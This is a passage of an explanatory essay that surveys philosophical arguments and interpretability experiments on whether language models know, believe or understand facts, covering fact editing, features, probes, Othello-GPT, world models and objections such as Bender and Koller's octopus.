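This reply weakens the constraint considerably. Closeness is a matter of degree, and a model may still process prompts with similar embeddings differently. "Paris is the capital of France" is presumably fairly close to "Paris is the capital of fashion", which expresses a different thought. Embeddings therefore make shared processing likely but don't guarantee it, so the case for tacit knowledge depends on experiments that test directly for a shared mechanism.

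### Finding and editing a fact

Budding relies on experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They first tried to find where GPT-J, an early language model, stores facts. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model answers "Paris". The researchers corrupted its internal activity until it no longer gave that answer, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which parts brought "Paris" back. This method, called causal tracing, pointed to components called multilayer perceptrons in the network's middle layers.

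Meng and colleagues suggested that these components work like a memory with keys and values. The internal pattern for "Eiffel Tower" is the key, and it retrieves a value that includes the tower's location. To test this, they calculated a new value and changed the model's weights so that the same key retrieved "Rome". If the components supply the location, the model should output "Rome" when asked where the tower is, however the question is worded.

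The edits mostly carried over to paraphrases and left most unrelated answers unchanged. Budding describes a similar edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, after which the model said that a person walking to it would pass the Brandenburg Gate. She also reports that editing what the model says about Paris and France carries over to other wordings. We would expect this if a shared mechanism produces the answers, and she treats it as preliminary evidence that some models have tacit knowledge.

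In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the experiments and found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the place that causal tracing had identified. A successful edit therefore does not show that the fact is stored where the edit was made. Budding suggests that a fact may be spread over several layers, in which case tracing finds only part of the mechanism. That would still be compatible with tacit knowledge, since Davies requires a common cause but does not require it to be in one place.

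An edit might also create a new common cause. If a model had memorised the answer to each question about the Eiffel Tower separately, a strong new link between the tower and Rome might override them all. The answers would then change together even though separate mechanisms produced them before the edit. The results for unrelated facts do not rule this out, because they show only that the new link does not affect everything.

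A more familiar objection is that an edited fact may not spread to its consequences. If a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome still directed visitors there by the Paris metro, the edit would have changed its answer to one question, however worded, without changing its broader representation of the world. Carrying over to paraphrases is a fairly easy test to pass, and the Brandenburg Gate reply, though more impressive, is a single example.

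The objection counts against belief under the coherence requirement that Fierro and colleagues use, since a model that fully believed the tower was in Rome would also believe what follows from that. It does not count against tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, because he requires a common cause only for answers that belong to the same pattern. The incoherence may, however, result from the edit itself. During training, a model can learn that the tower is in Paris along with many related facts about Paris, and the edit replaces only one of these connections. A person whose memory had been altered in this way might also head for the metro. How firmly models hold false facts that researchers implant is a question for other experiments.

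The edits also show that tacit knowledge differs from ordinary knowledge. After a successful edit, the model meets Davies's constraints for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" as well as it previously met them for "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". But nobody can know that the tower is in Rome, because that is false. Tacit knowledge concerns how a system produces its answers, which may be false or lack good grounds.

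Budding acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether "knowledge" is the right word. Knowing the capital of France seems to require concepts of France and of a capital, while tacit knowledge may involve no concepts. People can also use a belief in almost any situation, but they typically use tacit knowledge only for a particular task, such as forming sentences. She sets this dispute aside and focuses on what tacit knowledge can explain about a model's behaviour.

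### Features that work like concepts

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, address part of what is missing from Budding's account. They argue that models form internal states called features, which serve some of the functions of concepts. Each feature is a direction in the space of the model's internal activity, and the activity moves further in that direction when the text concerns a particular thing or property.

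Their main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active when text named or described the bridge, in several languages, and when the model received a picture of it. Researchers also checked whether the feature responded to bridges or famous landmarks in general, and found that only the Golden Gate Bridge produced its strongest activations. When they artificially amplified the feature, the model brought every conversation round to the bridge, even naming it as the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

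The absurd answer shows that the feature can affect what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature does in ordinary conversation, when nobody is amplifying it. One technique researchers use to find features is the sparse autoencoder, but Beckmann and Queloz note that some of the features it finds may be statistical artefacts and others may not hold up on new text.

They distinguish three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it has features that bring together the different ways of referring to a thing. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects features to represent facts, for example by linking Michael Jordan to basketball players. It has principled understanding, the highest level, if it has found a rule that explains many facts at once.

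Nothing about France in general implies that its capital is Paris, so a model has to learn that as a separate fact. It might have memorised "the Earth is round" in the same way, or it might connect the Earth's shape with gravity and be able to work out that other planets are round too. Similarly, it might have learned the gift custom as an isolated fact or as one case of a wider rule about not seeming greedy. The model would give the same answer to a simple question either way.

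The best evidence that networks can move from stored examples to rules is called grokking. A network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. If training continues for long enough, its performance on new examples can suddenly improve, sometimes until it is almost perfect. The network often becomes simpler inside at the same time, which suggests that it has replaced the memorised cases with something more compact. Grokking shows that this change can happen, but not that a particular model has made it for the shape of the Earth.

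Beckmann and Queloz write about understanding and do not claim that models know things as people do. They think models' understanding is radically different from ours, in part because models use mechanisms in parallel, and that researchers should stop treating whether models understand as a yes-or-no question. Their evidence still supports the case that models know things. If a model has features for France and Paris that work like concepts, the connection between them is harder to dismiss as a mere habit of putting one word after another.

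### When an inner state is a belief

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) consider the argument that models have beliefs because they know the capital of France and knowing involves believing. They find it too simple. A dictionary or railway timetable can teach people things without knowing anything itself, and tracks in the snow show which animals have passed without the snow knowing about them. A model might likewise carry information about France without believing anything.

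They argue that belief differs from other mental states that represent the world because it has what they call a standard of correctness. A false belief is defective just because it is false. If someone imagines that he is the head chef of a French restaurant, the imagining is not defective just because he isn't one.

By this test, a model that has only been pretrained probably has no beliefs. Its training rewards it for predicting how texts continue, whether or not the texts are true. On a page written by people who think the Earth is flat, the best prediction may be "flat". Such a model might represent the world accurately, but only because that helps it predict text. A simpler, less accurate representation would be better if it predicted text more efficiently.

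Hofweber and colleagues argue that if people reward a model for truthful answers during posttraining, its internal states may acquire the function of representing the truth, and could then be beliefs. They think the same might happen if a model receives images from a camera, or if developers deliberately select its training text for truth, but not if the text is mostly true by accident. On their view, ChatGPT may have beliefs even though the base model its developers started from does not.

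People who rate a model's answers can reward only what they believe to be true. Raters who have never visited a country may prefer a confident but mistaken account of its gift custom, and training would then reinforce the mistake. Children face a similar problem, since teachers reward the answers they think are right. But a child also has other contact with the world, so a model trained only on text and ratings has far fewer ways to correct its raters' errors.

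The standard of correctness does not answer the dictionary objection by itself, because a false dictionary entry is defective too. But a dictionary does not use its own entries, whereas the state in a language model that carries information about the capital of France can help produce the answer. Use and a standard of correctness together are still not enough for belief. A thermostat has a part that should register the temperature correctly and that controls the heating, but most people would not say that the thermostat believes the room is cold. Its reading has only one effect and does not combine with other information, while a belief about the weather can affect what someone wears, where she goes and what else she believes.

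The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed requirements that cover some of this ground. As Millière and Buckner report them, there are four:

- **Accuracy:** the state should track the truth.
- **Coherence:** it should be logically consistent, so that a model that represents "the Earth is round" as true represents "the Earth is not round" as false.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading the state should work for different subjects, such as astronomy and etiquette.
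- **Use:** the model should actually rely on the state in producing its output.

The requirement of use matters because researchers often look for beliefs with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity, and it may find information that the model never uses. Researchers can check for use by intervening on that activity. For example, they have found that erasing information about whether a subject is singular or plural makes a model worse at choosing the right verb form, so the model must have been using that information.

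Othello-GPT is a more elaborate example. Researchers trained this small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes of its internal activity could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. According to Millière and Buckner, later researchers altered the internal state for a square and found that the model chose moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it was using that state to play. Othello has a fixed set of squares and exact rules, however, and a comparable test would be much harder to run for everything a model has learned about France.

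Attempts to find a general internal state that represents truth have been less successful. Levinstein and Herrmann tested popular methods of training probes to separate true statements from false ones. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements used in training. They may have learned to recognise something that often accompanies truth, such as the style of a simple positive sentence from Wikipedia. Their failure does not show that models lack beliefs, just as a bad lie detector does not show that people lack them. But this method has not yet produced the evidence that the affirmative view needs.

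Hofweber and colleagues propose to measure a model's degree of belief from its answers instead. They ask "Is it the case that p?", where p is any statement, and add up the probabilities of all the ways in which the model could say yes or no. The degree of belief, or credence, is then:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here as(p) is the total probability of assenting and ds(p) is the total probability of dissenting. The formula ignores every other reply. Suppose someone asks a model whether people in a certain country wait to open presents, and it gives a probability of 0.54 to assenting, 0.06 to dissenting and 0.40 to replies like "it depends on the family". Its credence that they wait is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06), which is 0.9.

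That seems too high in this case. Hofweber and colleagues leave out the other replies because a model may avoid a question for reasons unrelated to its beliefs, for example by saying that as an AI it cannot discuss the matter. But "it depends on the family" may be how a model would express doubt about the custom. Millière and Buckner attribute a more general worry to Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, which is that the probability that a model writes "yes" is a fact about words, and it is unclear how to infer from it the model's confidence in what a statement says. Hofweber and colleagues also accept that their method would not work for a model able to lie.

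None of these measures settles whether a model has the dispositions to act that Goldstein and Levinstein look for. Language agents, which combine a model with components such as memory and tools, may come closer to having them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many theories of belief allow such systems to have beliefs, including the theory that beliefs are dispositions to behave and think in certain ways. Psychofunctionalism, which defines belief by its role in an empirical theory of human cognition, leaves the question open.

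Suppose a language agent is planning a birthday party and reads that the country has dropped its custom against opening presents in front of guests. It records the change, adds half an hour for opening presents to the schedule, and tells the guests to expect it. Its record of the custom then plays much of the role that a belief would play for a human planner. A chatbot that only answers a question about the custom, however accurately, provides less evidence that it has something like a belief.

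## The case that models have a different kind of knowledge

Most people who argue that language models know things try to show that models meet the same conditions that people meet. In *From task structures to world models* (2023), the psychologist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul, both at Yale, instead start by granting that models have a kind of knowledge they call instrumental. They then ask how much of it amounts to worldly knowledge, their term for the kind people ordinarily have, and suspect that in most realistic settings only a limited part does.

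### Knowledge as success at tasks

A system has instrumental knowledge because of what it can do. A model demonstrates this knowledge by giving relevant and often approximately true answers to a wide enough range of prompts. Unlike tacit knowledge, instrumental knowledge does not require a single inner mechanism behind each group of answers.

Yildirim and Paul trace this ability to the tasks that ordinary text contains. A summary usually follows "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") at the end of a long internet post, and an English sentence next to a French one may be its translation. A network that can tell which task the text involves should predict the next word better than one that relies only on which words tend to go together. Researchers at OpenAI speculated in 2019 that accurate prediction may depend on recognizing the task. According to Yildirim and Paul, a trained model also infers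 the structure of the task from a user's prompt and predicts each word accordingly.

Translation is their example of instrumental knowledge that may involve very little knowledge of the world. Most progress in machine translation has come from statistical methods that don't formally analyze meaning. A model might learn how Japanese phrases correspond to English ones, and so correctly translate a sentence about unopened presents without representing presents, hosts or guests.

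Yildirim and Paul argue that instrumental knowledge is more than command of a language. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald et al., 2023) distinguishes formal competence, which covers the rules and statistical patterns of a language, from functional competence, which includes knowledge of the things people talk about. According to the paper, people with language deficits can often still reason about objects and events presented without words. Yildirim and Paul argue that even models without posttraining go beyond formal competence, because they can learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their weights. They also argue that posttraining adapts only certain output stages of a network, which seems too little to explain everything assistants can do. This second argument is weaker, because some posttraining methods adjust all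 the weights and the claim is true of the others at most.

### What worldly knowledge would require

Worldly knowledge depends on a world model, which is a representation that preserves the structure of real things and processes. A street map is a simple example, because a church that is between the station and the river also appears between them on the map. A world model in Yildirim and Paul's sense must also capture causes, so that whoever has it can work out what would happen if something changed. Cognitive scientists use the idea to explain how people predict the movement of objects, find their way around and guess what others want.

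A person can work out that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball by imagining both, without ever having heard it said. When Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 which was easier, it answered correctly all ten times. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it answered wrongly eight times out of ten, although the change of words would not affect someone who was imagining the objects. They suggest that the model may have been comparing how plausible the phrases were, using patterns in its training text that were good enough for balls and boxes but less reliable for rarer wording.

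This is one pair of questions, put to a model from 2023. A newer model that answered both correctly might represent the objects better, or it might have been trained on the published example. Mahowald and colleagues point out that people are much more likely to write about new or unusual things than about what everybody knows, which can make such questions hard for a system that learns from text.

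### How far text could supply a world model

Yildirim and Paul suggest that a model could learn about the world by compressing text. A network has too few weights to memorise its training text, so it has to store the text in a shorter form. Often the shortest way to store a set of observations is to represent what produced them. For example, the one-line law of falling bodies can replace a table of how long a ball takes to fall from each of a thousand heights. Similarly, representing the world may be an efficient way to predict what people write about it. Yildirim and Paul acknowledge that this is a "leap of faith", since a network can compress text in many ways, some of which capture only approximate patterns among the words. *Collective predictive coding hypothesis* offers the related speculation that a language pools what many people have observed, so a model that learns the language also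 picks up some of those observations.

Othello-GPT, which learned to represent the board from lists of moves alone, is their best evidence that predicting the next token can recover the process that produced the data. But they caution that the network saw more than a million examples from a very small domain, and that nobody knows whether even the largest collections of text cover the real world as densely as needed. They also note that every square on the board had its own token, whereas most things people write about do not divide up so neatly, and that a full world model might take a great deal of computation.

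The results for models trained on natural language are weaker. Yildirim and Paul describe a study by Abdou and colleagues, who compared the distances between colours in language models with those in a standard map of human colour perception. The correlation was roughly 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. In another study, Patel and Pavlick gave larger models, including GPT-3, a few examples from one hue, such as red, and the models did better than chance on other colours. Yildirim and Paul expected better models to match more closely, but they still found the weak correlation telling, because colour has a simple structure and presumably comes up often in training text, while most of what people write about is far more complicated.

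They conclude that worldly knowledge comes in degrees. A rough mental picture is enough to predict whether a liquid will run left or right, but predicting its exact path takes a detailed one. Training should likewise produce a world model only as detailed as is useful for common tasks. A model would then do well on questions that need a rough picture and worse on those that need a detailed one. Nobody can easily see or control how detailed a particular model's picture is.

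In *LLMs don't know anything*, a 2024 reply, Goddu, Noë and Thompson deny that prediction could ever lead to an understanding of causes. They describe coloured lights on a wall that repeatedly go green, yellow, red. Anyone can predict that green comes after red without realising that a traffic light outside produces the colours, or knowing what would change them. They argue that people acquire the idea of a cause through their own and other people's goal-directed actions.

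The lights are a much poorer source than most text, which is full of reports of what happened when somebody changed something. Othello-GPT is also an awkward case for this reply, because the network came to represent the board without ever seeing it, and the board is related to the list of moves roughly as the traffic light is related to the colours on the wall. Goddu and colleagues could answer that a network can represent a board without understanding that one thing causes another. That may be right, but they would then need to say what a model would have to do to show this understanding.

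### From roundworms to travel advice

In *Knowledge in Animals and Machines*, Paul sets out to engineer a concept of knowledge. Conceptual engineering means designing or revising a concept to serve some purpose, rather than describing how people already use a word. Her taxonomy runs from the roundworm *C. elegans* to language models. A taxonomy this broad is attractive because a worm that reliably finds food seems to have something resembling knowledge of its surroundings, even though it sounds wrong to say that it holds beliefs about where the food is.

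One of Paul's examples is travel advice about the Koraku-en Garden in Japan. The distinction between instrumental and worldly knowledge applies easily to such advice. Suppose a traveller asks a model how to spend a morning there, and the model suggests when to arrive and what to see first. The model may give good advice by combining what visitors usually write, without representing the layout of the garden. If a footbridge is closed, someone who has walked round the garden can picture another way to the other side. A model that has no map in its prompt can do this only if it has learned something like a map.

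In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea discusses the philosopher Sarah Fisher's observation that language models do not seem to have a cognitive map of space and lack many of the systems people use to simulate events. If that is right, the model will be little help when the bridge is closed. But it is hard to establish that models lack spatial representations in general, and a model might have learned at least the rough layout of a garden that many visitors have described.

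On this distinction, a model that answers varied questions about the shape of the Earth has instrumental knowledge that the Earth is round. To have worldly knowledge as well, it would need to use a representation of a globe. One way to test for this is to ask for the initial direction of the shortest route between two places. Madrid and New York are at nearly the same latitude, so New York looks due west of Madrid on most wall maps, but the shortest route from Madrid starts out north-west. A model may have read about well-known routes, so a tester should choose pairs of small towns that nobody is likely to have compared. The Earth's shape is one of the likelier cases of worldly knowledge in a language model, because a sphere has a simple structure and people have written about the Earth's shape at length.

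On Yildirim and Paul's account, a model could also have worldly knowledge of the gift custom, because world models can represent agents with beliefs and desires. The relevant world model would contain a host who does not want to seem greedy and a guest who expects her to wait. Someone with that world model can work out what the host should do if the guest mentions that the parcel contains ice cream. A language model with purely instrumental knowledge could answer the questions that etiquette guides usually cover and still get the ice cream case wrong. However, the studies that Yildirim and Paul review deal with a board game, a simple programming language, proteins and colours. None tested whether models represent what people expect of one another, so it is much less clear whether models have any worldly knowledge of the custom.

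### Whether instrumental knowledge has to be true

Yildirim and Paul's glossary defines instrumental knowledge as knowledge of true propositions that a system has because of its abilities. Under this definition, as with ordinary knowledge, only true propositions can be known. The requirement in their main text is weaker, because responses need only be successful and *often approximately* truth-preserving.

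Describing instrumental knowledge as an ability differs from describing it as knowledge of true propositions when a task does not call for the truth. To summarise a flat-Earth pamphlet well, a model has to write that the Earth is flat, and the ability it uses is the same whatever the pamphlet claims. If instrumental knowledge is an ability, it is closer to knowing how, and "true" does not apply to it. If it is knowledge of true propositions, it also depends on the world, and a model could lose some of it just because a country dropped its gift custom.

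The glossary's definition also has an odd result for GPT-4. The model demonstrated instrumental knowledge that a ball on a box is easier to balance than a box on a ball, but not for a sphere and a cube. If a person gave the same answers, we would probably doubt that she had known the first fact, because the two questions describe nearly the same situation. Instrumental knowledge seems to depend on a question's wording in a way that ordinary knowledge does not. This supports Yildirim and Paul's claim that it is a different kind of knowledge, though it may also make people less willing to call it knowledge.

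### What people know from books

Much of what people know about distant things also comes from text. Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence*, observe that people's knowledge goes far beyond their own experience largely because of language. Few people who say the Earth is round have measured it, and many would probably say the shortest route from Madrid to New York is due west. They can correctly state the Earth's shape and draw a few familiar conclusions from it, but they don't think of routes as paths on a globe. By Yildirim and Paul's standard, their worldly knowledge is coarse.

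Some human knowledge may be almost entirely instrumental. A student can learn that quarks have fractional electric charge and answer exam questions about it without having a picture of a quark that she could use for anything else. If we say that she knows this fact, it seems unfair to deny that a model knows it because the model lacks a world model of quarks. We could instead say that she only half knows it, as many teachers would.

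Still, unlike a model trained only on text, she can draw on having handled iron pans and felt their weight when she reads that the Earth's core is mostly iron. She learns the fact from a book, but some of what she uses to understand it comes from experience. How much this matters depends partly on what a reader needs in order to learn from other people's testimony. People, like models, probably have a mix of instrumental and worldly knowledge, though in different proportions, so Yildirim and Paul's distinction between the two does not separate machines from humans.

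### Whether a new sense of "know" answers the question

Engineers have long called a computer's storage its "memory". The name is useful, but it did not settle whether computers remember anything as people do. Similarly, someone who wonders whether ChatGPT knows that the Earth is round may feel that "yes, instrumentally" does not answer her question.

*Kornblith versus Sosa on grades of knowledge* offers three tests for judging such proposals. The paper applies them to Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal knowledge and reflective knowledge. Reflective knowledge also requires competence in judging how likely one is to be right. The distinction must belong to a plausible wider theory of knowledge, must not reduce to one that philosophers already have, and must be worth drawing.

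The idea of instrumental knowledge is most open to the objection that it isn't new. If it means knowing how to perform tasks, philosophers have had the idea at least since Ryle, and hardly anyone denies that models can perform tasks. If it means a reliable tendency to give true answers, it resembles the weak sense of "know" in which anyone who answers "Vienna" knows the capital of Austria. But Yildirim and Paul add an account of where the ability comes from, which neither older idea includes.

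One reason to draw the distinction is that it leads to predictions. A model with little worldly knowledge should fail when the wording is rare or when the answer depends on details people seldom write down, even if it does well on the usual questions. A traveller at a closed footbridge therefore has good reason to care which kind of knowledge her adviser has.

Goddu and colleagues object to the name "instrumental knowledge." Psychologists normally use "instrumental" for what people and other animals learn about the results of their own actions, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. In that sense, a system that only predicts has no instrumental knowledge. Yildirim and Paul could meet this objection by choosing another word. It would be harder for them to answer Goddu and colleagues' broader claim that a token generator, like a map, has no knowledge of any kind.

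*Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition* also treats models as different in kind. It says that a model constructs an internal reality from its training text, and that demanding the model replicate human traits perfectly is a category error. This is a fair warning against marking models down for every difference from people. But someone who asks whether a model knows that the Earth is round is asking about the Earth, and is not necessarily demanding that the model resemble a human. If the model's internal reality represents only how people write about the Earth, that person has a reason to say the model does not know that the Earth is round.

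Yildirim and Paul say that instrumental knowledge must include some worldly content to count as knowledge in the ordinary sense, and they leave how much it includes to further research. They therefore replace the original question with one that experiments can address, at least for readers who agree that ordinary knowledge requires only the use of a world model. No result about a model's representations will satisfy a reader who thinks knowledge also requires being an agent or having something at stake in the answer.

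## The case that language models do not know

People who deny that language models know anything tend to rely on one of two arguments. The first is that a model produces plausible text but never forms a judgement, weighs the evidence for it, or holds back when the evidence is poor. The second is that knowing something partly means being answerable for saying it, and nobody can hold a model answerable for what it says. The arguments need separate replies because engineers might one day build a system that forms judgements, but better answers alone would not make a model answerable for them.

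### Plausible text without judgement

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) set out the argument from process in detail. They divide human judgement into seven stages, pair each with a step in a language model, and find a difference, or "fault line", at every stage.

People start from what they see and hear in the company of others, whereas a model starts from text. Given only a transcript, it might misclassify the threat "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral remark. People then identify objects, agents and intentions in the scene, while the model's software only splits text into tokens. A split in the wrong place can obscure a prefix that means "not". People interpret what they have taken in using memories of particular events, concepts learned over years, and a sense of how objects and minds behave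 that develops in early childhood. According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, a model has only statistical associations between words.

The other four differences concern motives, causes, doubt and stakes. People use their goals to decide what matters, and a model has no goals of its own. People reason about causes, while models rely on correlations and do markedly worse when researchers ask about unfamiliar or hypothetical causes. People can notice that they are unsure and decline to judge, and even young children can admit that they don't know something. A model always has to produce an output, and if it writes "I'm not sure", that is only more text. Finally, a person commits herself to a judgement and may lose a friendship or a job if she is wrong, whereas a model loses nothing.

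Several of these differences have little to do with whether a model knows that the Earth is round. A pupil who does not care what shape the Earth is can still know that it is round. Tokenisation is closer to what happens in the eye before the brain recognises anything than to the whole of human perception, and a model's later layers process the tokens much further. Reasoning about causes and noticing one's own uncertainty matter more, because they affect whether a belief has good grounds. But the claim that models cannot monitor themselves at all is too strong. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, strongly opposes treating models as knowers, yet he cites studies in which models showed some ability to estimate their own knowledge. A model must always produce some text, but that text can be a refusal to answer. How reliably models admit ignorance is an empirical question.

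Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue from the way models generate text, which they describe as a random walk from one token to the next. No step checks whether the sentence is true. They regard invention, usually called hallucination, as what such a system does by default, because the same process produces both true and invented answers. Its answers are true when probable words happen to match the facts.

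Probable words about the shape of the Earth match the facts because most people who write about it rely indirectly on measurements. "Happen to" makes this match sound like luck. The random walk also does not support Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim that models lack representations of the world. Othello-GPT also produces its moves token by token, and researchers found that it used an internal representation of the board to do so.

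Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the term "Epistemia" for what happens when people rely on text from language models and the plausibility of the wording replaces any evaluation of the claim. Someone who uses a search engine has to compare the documents it lists, whereas a chatbot gives her one finished answer, so she feels that she knows without having judged the claim. Fluency and confidence encourage this because people take both as signs of accuracy. In a classic mock-trial study, jurors found the more confident witnesses more credible. Quattrociocchi and colleagues insist that Epistemia persists even when the answers are correct. They regard retrieval and other tools as partial remedies, which may even make matters worse by making the answers more persuasive.

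This is a sensible warning to users, but it does not show that the model lacks knowledge. A patient who accepts whatever a good doctor tells her also skips the evaluation, but the doctor still knows medicine. The argument works only if a model, unlike the doctor, cannot test or withdraw a claim.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) had already made the more basic objection that a model does not understand its own words. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages by telegraph through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is extremely good at detecting statistical patterns, and after listening long enough it can predict how B will reply.

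One day the octopus cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a catapult she has built for throwing coconuts, it can reply with praise, because B often did so in similar exchanges. Then a bear attacks A. She writes that she has some sticks and asks how to defend herself, but the octopus cannot help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form, the words themselves, cannot learn meaning, even in principle. They define meaning as the connection between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which may concern things in the world. If they are right, a model trained only on text can produce the sentence "the Earth is round" but cannot know that the Earth is round, because nothing connects its word "Earth" with the Earth.

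The bear example is an unfair test of today's models, because the octopus had overheard only two people, who presumably never discussed bears, while a model's training text contains many accounts of bear attacks and how people survived them. A model could probably give A reasonable advice. Bender and Koller could answer that good advice would not show understanding, because their claim is about what form alone can supply in principle. But then the octopus's failure isn't evidence for their claim either. We would have to decide whether an octopus whose advice saved A's life understood the word "bear", and people's intuitions about that will probably differ.

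Othello-GPT recovered the layout of a board from symbols alone, which might seem to count against the octopus argument. A defender of the argument can reply that the network learned a structure, but that nothing made the structure about an Othello board rather than about anything else with 64 places and the same rules. This reply seems fair. But the argument applies to models trained only on form, which is a narrower scope than people often assume. Developers train many current models on images as well as text, and posttraining adds people's judgements of the answers. It is a further question whether these additions supply what was missing.

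### Whether the warrant has to be inside the model

In *Beyond Epistemia*, a direct reply to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, Cabitza and Colombo (2026) accept that Epistemia is a real danger and that a model is not a knower comparable to a human being. They object that the comparison between the two includes a person's body, upbringing, colleagues and the institutions that catch her mistakes, but leaves out the documents a model retrieves and the people who check its output. They suggest that comparing tokenisation with perception is like comparing the movement of a pen with the interpretation of the legal argument written with it.

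They also think the comparison makes people look better than they are, since people often mistake correlations for causes, express more confidence than they should, and fail to suspend judgement. Science is reliable largely because its practices compensate for these weaknesses, through written records, replication and hostile review. Cabitza and Colombo hold that a claim gets its warrant from practices like these. A telescope perceives nothing and a database has no memories of its own life, but both contribute to knowledge when people use them within a practice that controls how they work and who is responsible for the results.

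They illustrate this with two clinicians. One asks a general-purpose model a medical question and reads the answer. The other uses the same model inside a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, displays them separately from the model's summary, and shows where the sources conflict. She must check and countersign any statement before it enters the patient's record. The model may work identically in both cases, but the second clinician has much better grounds for what she writes.

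This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a model's lack of inner judgement makes its output worthless as a source of knowledge. But it doesn't show that the model knows anything, just as the telescope's usefulness doesn't show that it knows where Jupiter is. The second clinician knows what the guideline recommends, and the model helped her find out. The reply does raise a difficulty for the argument from process, though. If people depend so heavily on practices outside their own heads, it is hard to see why a knower must do all the evaluation internally.

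### How people know the age of the Earth

Most people who say that the Earth is about four and a half billion years old believe it because a teacher or a book told them. Few of them weighed the evidence, and many could not say what it is. Philosophers call this learning by testimony, and they generally accept that people can gain knowledge this way. If knowing a fact required evaluating it for oneself, hardly anyone would know how old the Earth is.

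Quattrociocchi and colleagues could answer that a listener evaluates the speaker even when she cannot evaluate the claim. Philosophers disagree about how much she has to evaluate the speaker. On a view that goes back to David Hume, she needs her own evidence that people like the speaker are usually right. On a view associated with Thomas Reid, she may trust what she hears unless something counts against it. Even on Reid's view, she should be able to respond to signs that the speaker is joking or confused.

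A language model has something a little like this ability. To predict text well, it has to distinguish a geology textbook from a pamphlet claiming that the Earth is six thousand years old, because the two continue differently. Posttraining can then steer its answers towards the textbook. A model trained mostly on such pamphlets would presumably repeat their claims. But a child who grew up among the people who wrote them would probably repeat them too, and we don't conclude from this that children who were taught the Earth's correct age don't know it.

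*Norm Participation Grounds Language* (Schlangen, 2022) notes that people can inherit the right to make a claim through testimony. A pupil can inherit the right to state a rock's age from her teacher, who got it from a textbook, whose author relied on the people who dated the rock. Search engines preserve such chains because they direct users to documents that have reputations of their own. The paper argues that using a language model as a store of answers breaks these chains without replacing them.

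That is a good reason for a user to want sources, but a weaker reason to deny that the model knows. The pupil may have forgotten who told her. But her teacher presented the figure as true and would have been at fault if it was not. A model's training text mixes textbooks with novels, jokes and advertisements, and nobody vouches for the whole collection. This difference matters only if testimony depends on people who take responsibility for what they say, and the argument from process does not explain why that should be necessary.

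### Learning from a make-believe speaker

Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless on nearly every major theory of what gives words their meaning. Some theories require an intention to communicate. Others require a speaker who follows conventions and could have done otherwise, or the right causal connection between a speaker's words and things in the world. But if a chatbot's words mean nothing, it is puzzling how people learn from them every day, as when someone asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and hears "Ouagadougou."

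His solution is that people treat the output as meaningful within a game of make-believe. An actor can stab Caesar with a banana if the audience imagines a dagger, whatever the banana farmer intended. Similarly, a chatbot's text is a prop that leads the user to imagine a character who has said something.

Mallory tests this on ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it, even though she had watched him write it. He thought the program had induced delusional thinking. Mallory thinks she was more like a theatregoer who cries at a character's death. If she had believed the program was a person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night.

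Make-believe can also teach people about the real world. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where it is by imagining a boot. The marks on a pocket calculator's display correspond reliably to the right results, so people who read them as numbers learn arithmetic facts, even though the calculator does not intend them as numbers. A Ouija board is not reliable in this way. Mallory can therefore say that a good chatbot gives its users knowledge by "quasi-testimony", without claiming that the chatbot itself knows anything.

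The calculator comparison does not depend on the make-believe claim, which is more doubtful. A traveller who asks a chatbot about the local gift custom does not seem to be pretending anything. Mallory argues that users would otherwise have to be deluded, possibly on an unprecedented scale, which he finds less plausible. But the traveller could sincerely believe that the chatbot answers her questions without taking it for a person, and that belief, even if false, would hardly be a delusion. Mallory also limits his theory to the chatbots of his time, and he treats whether a chatbot's words have meaning as a separate question from whether its network represents anything. A parrot's brain can represent its surroundings even if its speech means nothing. So even if Mallory is right, a model could still have some of the inner states that its defenders describe.

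### Answering for what one says

If a friend gives the traveller bad advice about presents, she can complain to him and he may have to explain himself, but complaining to a calculator is pointless. The argument from standing builds on this difference. Its main source is *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, a 1956 essay by the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. Sellars argues that when we call a state knowing, we place it in "the logical space of reasons", in which people justify what they say and must be able to do so. He denies that we are giving an empirical description of the state.

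On Sellars's view, to say that someone knows the Earth is round is partly to say that she is entitled to claim it and that other people may ask her for reasons. Knowledge is in this respect like a debt. If a man owes his sister ten pounds, the debt consists in what she may demand of him, so examining his body won't reveal it the way a tape measure reveals his height.

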